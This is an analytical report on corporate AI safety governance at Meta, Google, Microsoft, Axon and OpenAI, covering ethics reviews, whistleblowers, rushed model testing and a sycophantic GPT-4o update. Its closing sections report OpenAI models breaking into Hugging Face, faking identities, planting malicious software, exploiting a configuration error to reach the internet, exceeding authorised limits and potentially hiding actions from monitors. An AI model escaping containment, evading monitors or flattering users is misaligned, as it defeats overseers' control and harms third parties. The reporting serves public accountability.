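In several trials in 2026, judges and juries considered Meta's attitude to safety. The largest was a federal case in Oakland, California, in which states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children and misleading the public about the harm. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at the company for eight years, testified that safety was "not a meaningful priority" and that the culture Zuckerberg had created made effective features nearly impossible to deliver. KERA News' *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, replied that the company had tried to address the risks and had not deceived anyone. Béjar knew the work at first hand, but he left in 2021 and had little direct knowledge of staffing after that.

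According to court filings in related cases, Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that Meta suspended an account for prostitution or sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation. Meta said such claims relied on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Scripps News' *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*. The plaintiffs also say Meta stopped a study after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Spider's Web's *Meta ukrywała dowody. Grube ustalenia z procesu pogrążają Facebooka i Instagrama* (2025) describes the study and Meta's internal explanation that media coverage had contaminated the results. At least some of the researchers thought the results were sound.

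Meta settled the Oakland case on 26 August, soon after the trial began. It agreed to pay $17bn to resolve claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Because Meta continued to deny wrongdoing and the case never reached a verdict, the settlement doesn't confirm Béjar's account.

In another case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded a young woman $6m, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). Meta, whose share was $4.2m, appealed. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn after a jury found that it had misled users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal that order too.

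Testimony in New Mexico bore on Meta's priorities, though neither verdict addressed how many people the company should have employed on safety. Salvatore (2026), in *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*, reported that Meta's longtime head of content policy considered it "less of a concern" to leave some harmful posts up for days than to remove an acceptable post by a high-profile account. The 95% threshold for advertisers reflected the same preference for avoiding mistaken removals.

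The $17bn settlement, payable over ten years, averages $1.7bn a year, or about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Its design requirements could matter more. If the judge approves them, teenagers in the participating states will get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and most will be unable to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Meta would have to keep these limits however much advertising revenue it lost.

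## Google and Microsoft: how internal ethics review works

Google and Microsoft both review AI products internally before release. Their staff still examine the products the companies consider riskiest, whereas Meta planned to automate most of its risk assessments. Outsiders cannot attend these reviews, so they have to rely on the companies' own reports, disputes that became public, and researchers' interviews with the people who do the work.

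### How Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office tasks on a user's instructions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the agent.

Microsoft staff who want to release a generative AI product first answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign safety requirements. A product needs a closer examination, called a Sensitive Use review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team must then notify the company's Office of Responsible AI, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on a user's behalf.

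The office's Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's products to find weaknesses. They identified hazards including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The developers then tested Cowork and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It can access only what the user can access, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released the agent to early-access customers in late March 2026, made it generally available in June, and published a document on its uses and limits. The company doesn't say which safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the developers had planned anyway.

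The Responsible AI Council is above the reviewers and is made up of corporate vice-presidents from all parts of the business. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice-president for AI, lead the council. Microsoft does not explain in its account who decides when reviewers and a product team disagree. If such a dispute reached the council, Scott would be helping to lead it while also having a stake in the company's AI products.

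Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period. It breaks down the sensitive cases by technology and industry but not by outcome, so the figures show the reviewers' workload but not how many launches they delayed, changed or refused.

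### How Google reviewed Gemini 3

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two routes to release. A new model goes to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which has the authority to approve it. Applications built on the model go through Google's launch software and a central group of risk experts, and some also go to forums for particular kinds of product.

Google's teams first tested Gemini 3, released in November 2025, against the company's content policies and its safety framework for frontier models. Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. It then published a model card, which summarises the model's design and uses, and a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy. Outsiders can examine that reasoning but cannot see whether anyone on the forum objected. In its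 description of the forum, Google does not name the members or say who can overrule them.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. Senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on the council. It advises on long-term risks and opportunities but does not approve individual launches.

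### Refused customers and an overruled review

Both companies have turned down business on ethical grounds. In 2019 Smith said that Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft has since said it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google had rejected a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate by race or gender.

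Each refusal lost the company a customer, but stopping a flagship product would cost far more money, and reviewers at Google appear to have failed when they tried. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, since Google considered it an experiment. Google had released Bard to a limited number of users in March 2023.

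The accounts conflict on whether Gennai weakened the review. But even by her account, the people who had examined Bard most closely had no say in whether to launch it.

### Two outside boards without a veto

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council never met, so it is unknown whether Google would have taken its advice.

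The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police cameras, lasted for several years. Its 13 members included experts in AI, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement (Henriquez, 2022, *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*). They had no veto but did influence the company. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. The members could also see planned products early and write publicly about them.

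In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where doing so might keep an officer from firing a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need. On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and public places, with surveillance cameras streaming live. The Markup (2023) reported that the board had spent over a year on the drone project without considering mass shootings as a use.

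Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. They had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, but it had broken its commitment to consult them. The same day, chief executive Rick Smith paused the Taser drone project. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes him as saying that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation".

The resignations achieved within a day what the vote had not, probably because they were public and embarrassing. But the members could resign only once, and after leaving they could no longer see Axon's plans early. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

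### Timnit Gebru and the review of research

Google also reviews its employees' research papers before publication. In 2020 such a review ended in the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and can mislead people with fluent writing. Google was developing such models and using them in its products.

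In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She replied that she would work out a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected. She also emailed colleagues, criticising Google's treatment of her and its work on diversity. On 2 December Google cited that email and told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

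Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference's deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

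Neither the missed deadline nor the gaps in the literature review clearly required Gebru's paper to be withdrawn. A missed deadline is a fair reason to hold back a paper, and authors can usually fix such gaps by revising. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Reuters also reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020, and that a manager had told staff to "strike a positive tone" in another paper. This shows that Google had given managers a say in how critical its researchers could sound, though it doesn't prove that the company blocked Gebru's paper to protect its products.

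Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised to examine what had happened. In February 2021 Google said it would change how it handled departures and streamline its review of papers. That month it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led Gebru's team with her. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

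### From the weapons pledge to the Pentagon

Google's reviewers apply AI principles that the company wrote in 2018 after a dispute over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2026) reports that employees signed an open letter, several resigned, and managers who had first defended the contract decided not to renew it. The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

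In February 2025 Google removed both pledges, saying it needed to help democratic governments keep up in the global contest over AI. The current principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a ban and must argue that its risks outweigh its benefits. In Google's favour, it changed the rule openly before expanding its military work. The Pentagon launched a service built on Gemini in December 2025, and Google extended its access to classified networks in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

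The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) reported that a former employee had complained to the SEC about Google's conduct while the pledges still applied. According to documents in the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google in July 2024 to help Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. The complainant alleges that this broke Google's principles and therefore misled investors. The complainant also called Google's usual ethics review "robust" but said the company applied a double standard to Israel and Gaza.

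Google replied that it had given standard help-desk information and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The spending argument is weak because Google charges 15 cents a minute to track objects in video after the first 1,000 minutes, so $200 would buy about 1,300 more minutes, or 22 hours. This comparison is rough, since the price is for a separate video service, not Gemini. Google's stronger points are that the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself, and that the complaint cites no specific evidence that the work supported operations in Gaza.

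Whoever is right, the case points to a gap in review. Google reviews models and products before launch, which would not cover an existing customer's request for technical support. Support staff would have had to recognise the problem themselves and report it.

Employees have also protested the new policy. An AI engineer in London emailed colleagues about the dropped pledge and handed out leaflets against Google's work for the Israeli government. In 2026 he brought a claim for unfair dismissal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. As with Gebru, the two sides disagree about whether he resigned. He says Google wrongly concluded that he had, and Google DeepMind disputes his account.

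### Microsoft closed one ethics team and expanded another

In 2020 Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team helped product designers apply them. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, explained the cut. He said that pressure from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella was "very, very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft closed the rest of the team in March 2023, while it was laying off 10,000 employees.

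Microsoft answered that it had spent six years adding people to the Office of Responsible AI and to product teams. Its published figures support this. In 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. A year later it had more than 400, over half of them full-time. Full-time staff therefore grew from roughly 120 to more than 200.

Microsoft did close the team and add staff, but the new staff may not have replaced what it lost. A central office can check that a product follows the rules, whereas the dissolved team had worked with designers while the product was still easy to change. The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written prompts, could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Platformer reported that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting the team's proposed remedies. Microsoft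 said it had modified the tool in response to the concerns.

### Shane Jones's complaint

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found other problems with the same image generator, by then called Copilot Designer. He did not work on the product and tested it in his own time. In December 2023 he reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used, to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, but took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft said his technique did not bypass the safety filters in its own products.

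In March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. CNBC reported that, in his tests, the prompt "car accident" had produced images of sexualised women beside wrecked cars, and other prompts had produced images of teenagers with assault rifles. CNBC's reporters recreated some of the images. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

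Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had strong internal channels for reporting them. Within days of the letters, it blocked several of the prompts Jones had used. It could evidently act quickly once the press was covering the problem, but blocking particular words does little to stop other prompts from producing the same pictures. Jones's images are good evidence that the review before launch had missed obvious hazards or accepted them.

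Microsoft was more cautious with its later image models. When it tested MAI-Image-1, released in 2025, the team noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even when the user had not asked for them. The team made the filter stricter, although this blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft also reports that it has updated its whistleblowing policy to cover concerns about AI. That would help someone in Jones's position report a problem, but the managers who receive the report still decide whether the product changes.

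### Why reviewers rely on persuasion

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviews suggest that these disputes reflect a common problem. Many interviewees said that their companies acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, and that staff often did this work on top of their normal jobs, without credit in their performance reviews.

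In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how reviewers try to change a product. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on responsible AI. Product staff were mostly friendly to reviewers, but reviewers lacked the authority to require changes. Product managers controlled the time and money, so reviewers had to persuade them. One reviewer found out who had the most influence in each team and made sure they were present. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help build a better product.

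Product managers resisted advice most when it threatened a launch date, and much of this resistance depended on when the advice came. Suppose a model needs better training data, which takes four weeks to collect. If a reviewer raises this at the design stage, the team can collect the data alongside other work without delaying the launch. If the reviewer raises it after training, collecting the data and retraining for six weeks would delay the launch by ten weeks. A manager willing to accept a three-week delay will agree to the first request and refuse the second, although the hazard is the same. Teams often came to the reviewers late, and reviewers said that early consultation went much better.

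Company targets put reviewers at a further disadvantage. An intern at a firm that earned money from users' attention had to show that leaving a feature unchanged would cost more than restricting it, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do so. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships reviewers relied on to persuade people, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

People who pressed too hard also feared for their careers, and several mentioned Gebru as a warning. One man left his company because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection if a problem appeared close to launch. These fears may have affected the study. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to, so the sample can't show how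 common each problem is.

The difficulty extends beyond ethics specialists. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses of their work. Even well-paid engineers often could not resolve these concerns, because doing so conflicted with their employers' incentives or they could not afford to lose their jobs. Training engineers to notice ethical problems would not help much with either obstacle.

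Companies have since made their procedures more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Recent studies describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards that were rare in earlier ones. But more than 120 of the 161 mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and if anything the finding is more credible because it is unflattering to their employer. The count doesn't show how severe the problem is at any one company.

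When review is compulsory, teams have to consult the reviewers, but the reviewers may still have to persuade whoever decides on the launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations with public commitments and established procedures for responsible AI, and found that competitive pressure made releases more urgent and limited how far staff could escalate concerns. Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but the findings match what reportedly happened to the reviewers of Bard.

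## OpenAI: compute, testing time and staff for safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fixed share of its compute on one safety problem, whereas reviewers at Google and Microsoft had to argue for time and money one product at a time. People who worked with the team responsible say it received only a small fraction of that share. OpenAI's staff have also complained that they had too little time to test new models, and since 2024 the company has dissolved or rearranged four teams concerned with safety. Yet in 2026 it twice paused its own training and held back a finished model.

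### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's usual method of alignment relied on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system far smarter than they are. The company thought such systems could arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to find a solution. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

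The plan needed a lot of compute. The team would build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, check it for faults, and then run it on a vast scale to align more powerful systems. The researchers would test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

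Leike later told The New Yorker that the promise had also been "a pretty effective retention tool" for researchers. The magazine estimated that the compute could have been worth more than $1bn. *OpenAI #16* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the magazine's investigation, reproduces both passages.

### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about half a dozen people who knew its work, and all said it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology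 officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, publicly thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

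Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman and Altman soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. His influence had protected the researchers more than OpenAI's public promise did. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be right if the shortage began early and then got worse.

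In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team told the magazine that most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips", so the team's share of useful computing power may have been smaller than its share of the hardware. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better machines for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

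### What 20% could have meant

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% in the first three years and most of the total in the last.

The phrase "secured to date" also makes a large difference because it ties the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units and the company's total then tripled every year, a growth rate assumed here to show the effect. The table gives the promised compute as a share of each year's total under the three readings.

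| Year | Company total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If OpenAI used 5 units a year, it would keep its promise in full, yet by the fourth year it would be putting only one five-hundredth of its compute into the problem. Readers of the announcement who expected a fifth of the company's future compute would have been badly mistaken, although the wording was public from the start.

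The reported 1–2% therefore does not prove on its own that OpenAI broke its word. If the total grew at a constant percentage rate from 100 to 300 units during the first year, it averaged about 182, and the team's 1–2% came to 1.8 to 3.6 units. That is only 9% to 18% of what the team should have had if it was due 20 units a year, but 36% to 73% if it was due 5. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, it was ahead of schedule.

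Two details of the announcement support the more generous readings. The plan needed most of its compute at the end, once there was an automated researcher to run. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count.

But OpenAI's reported behaviour doesn't fit a plan to provide the rest of the compute later. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had been following a schedule, she would have told him when to expect the rest. OpenAI then dissolved the team before the later years of the commitment. If it did keep the promise, it could still show this by publishing how much compute all its teams have used to align superintelligence since July 2023.

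In August 2026, OpenAI added monitoring to detect misbehaviour in its current models, using an extra 20% of the compute needed to run the monitored models. This compute wouldn't count towards the 20% that OpenAI pledged to Superalignment in 2023, because the company described that work as an addition to its efforts to make its current models safe.

### One week to test GPT-4o

Safety work at OpenAI was short of time as well as compute. In 2023 OpenAI and other AI companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and wrote a safety framework for the team's work. In the spring of 2024, GPT-4o became the first big model to go through the new procedure.

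The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal also published, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and the team fitted its tests into a single week. Employees received invitations to a launch party before testing began. One person objected that OpenAI had planned the party before "knowing if it was safe to launch". Others had complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass.

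A member of the Preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He had foreseen the problem and raised it with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat the experience. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

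The fallback was a sensible precaution. It made it easier for the testers to report a problem, because OpenAI could then have launched a slightly older model on the same day instead of cancelling a launch that the whole company was waiting for. However, it would have helped only if a week was long enough to find the problem, and the leaders had chosen the date before anyone knew whether it was.

### From six months to a few days

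A year later, the tests were reportedly even shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper compared the six months allowed for GPT-4, released in 2023, with the days allowed for the new o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

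Testers can train a model further on specialised material, for example in biology, and test it again to learn the worst it could do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on an unfinished version, called a checkpoint, instead of the released model. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical.

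METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had similar experiences. In February 2025 it got access to a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected that it would have got better performance from o3 with more effort.

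Short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is, because a hurried tester can easily miss a dangerous ability but is unlikely to find one that isn't there.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Six months for one model and a few days for another are indeed not directly comparable if software now does much of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw on any working day. Its chance of finding the flaw is 92% in 125 working days, or about six months, and 10% in five days. If automation makes each day five times as productive, the five-day chance rises to 40%, but the team is still more likely to miss the flaw than find it. Automation also helps most with known hazards, for which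 somebody has already written a test.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

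The company had changed several things at once, including rewarding the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone.

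OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". None of its tests before release measured sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for a while. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

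Nobody seems to have run out of time here. The testers noticed something, but OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test that could hardly have caught the fault. Like the training, the test relied on users' approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. Reviewers told Ali and colleagues that they had the same difficulty when they raised concerns without numbers and were overruled by people who had them.

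OpenAI promised that in future it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. On paper, this gave its testers a power that Google's reviewers of Bard never had. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to consider trying out new versions with volunteers first.

### Four teams in just over two years

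OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since the Superalignment team broke up.

| Team | Its work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and reassigned its members, about 25 people in all |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and society were ready for AI as capable as people | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
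| Mission Alignment | Explaining to staff and the public OpenAI's aim that AI should benefit everyone | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 and made its head, Josh Achiam, chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The number of closures is a poor measure of the size of the safety budget because the teams did very different work. Mission Alignment, for instance, was small and did not test models.

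In 2024, Altman and Brockman defended the first closure by writing that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" between safety work and model development. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

The experience of the Superalignment team supports both sides. It was a separate team with famous leaders and a public promise, but it still could not get the compute it asked for, so separation did little for it. However, the reorganisation changed what people worked on as well as where in the company they worked. According to Kahn, OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That may have been a good choice, but it meant that the problem to which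 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute became less of a priority within a year.

OpenAI told The Next Web that its Preparedness team had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself. All of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain should therefore see all the catastrophic risks together, which partly answers the criticism that nobody now does. The complaint about turnover remains unanswered. Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025, left in July 2026, and Achiam and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, moved to studying self-improving AI.

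### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of OpenAI's safeguards came in the same month, when two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and were looking for material for their hacking test. According to The Next Web, the breakout went on for months before anyone detected it, and the models faked identities and planted malicious software.

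Safety experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. By early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and must keep its records, and a Democratic senator had demanded details of its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, on 7 August. Later that month, it explained that preliminary tests had suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. At the same time, it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the rebuilding of its research environments. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers in September.

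Later in September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, through which it reached a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It tightened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, without internet access.

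OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back.

### A working budget or a late repair

The pauses are the strongest evidence against the view that OpenAI always puts products first. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that Altman accepted in September that evaluations and monitoring had significant costs and wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost". InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, reported that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Constantin noted that in August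 OpenAI's rival Anthropic had seen no need to pause.

OpenAI hasn't published this cost, so the following estimate is rough. Its revenue in August was running at more than $40bn a year. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, each two-week delay cost about $150m in sales, at least ten times the outside estimates of the computing bill for investigating the break-in.

Such spending reflects a healthy safety budget if the company found a hazard in its own tests and stopped before anyone was hurt. A company that stops after an accident to build protections it could have built earlier has spent too little on safety.

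By that standard, the August pause in training was mostly a repair. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that it should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models. It has since disconnected its training clusters from the internet and extended monitoring to every model that uses tools inside the company. Disconnecting a cluster is ordinary security engineering and needs no breakthrough in alignment, so OpenAI could probably have done it before letting models practise hacking there.

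There were other lapses besides the break-in. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but their number suggests a general weakness rather than a single flaw. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

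Before July, OpenAI could have had a financial reason to leave out the monitoring. If the models used $1bn of compute a year (an invented figure), monitoring them would cost $200m every year, while a two-week pause would cost $150m and only in years with a serious accident. The damage to Hugging Face would hardly appear in OpenAI's accounts. The firm in the first section dropped its safety programme because of the same calculation.

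There is no proof that anyone at OpenAI made that calculation. At BP, investigators found the memo in which a manager chose the narrower pipe to save $150,000, but no comparable record has come to light of an OpenAI employee asking for the extra monitoring before July and being refused because of the cost. The company may simply have underestimated its models, which found a previously unknown flaw.

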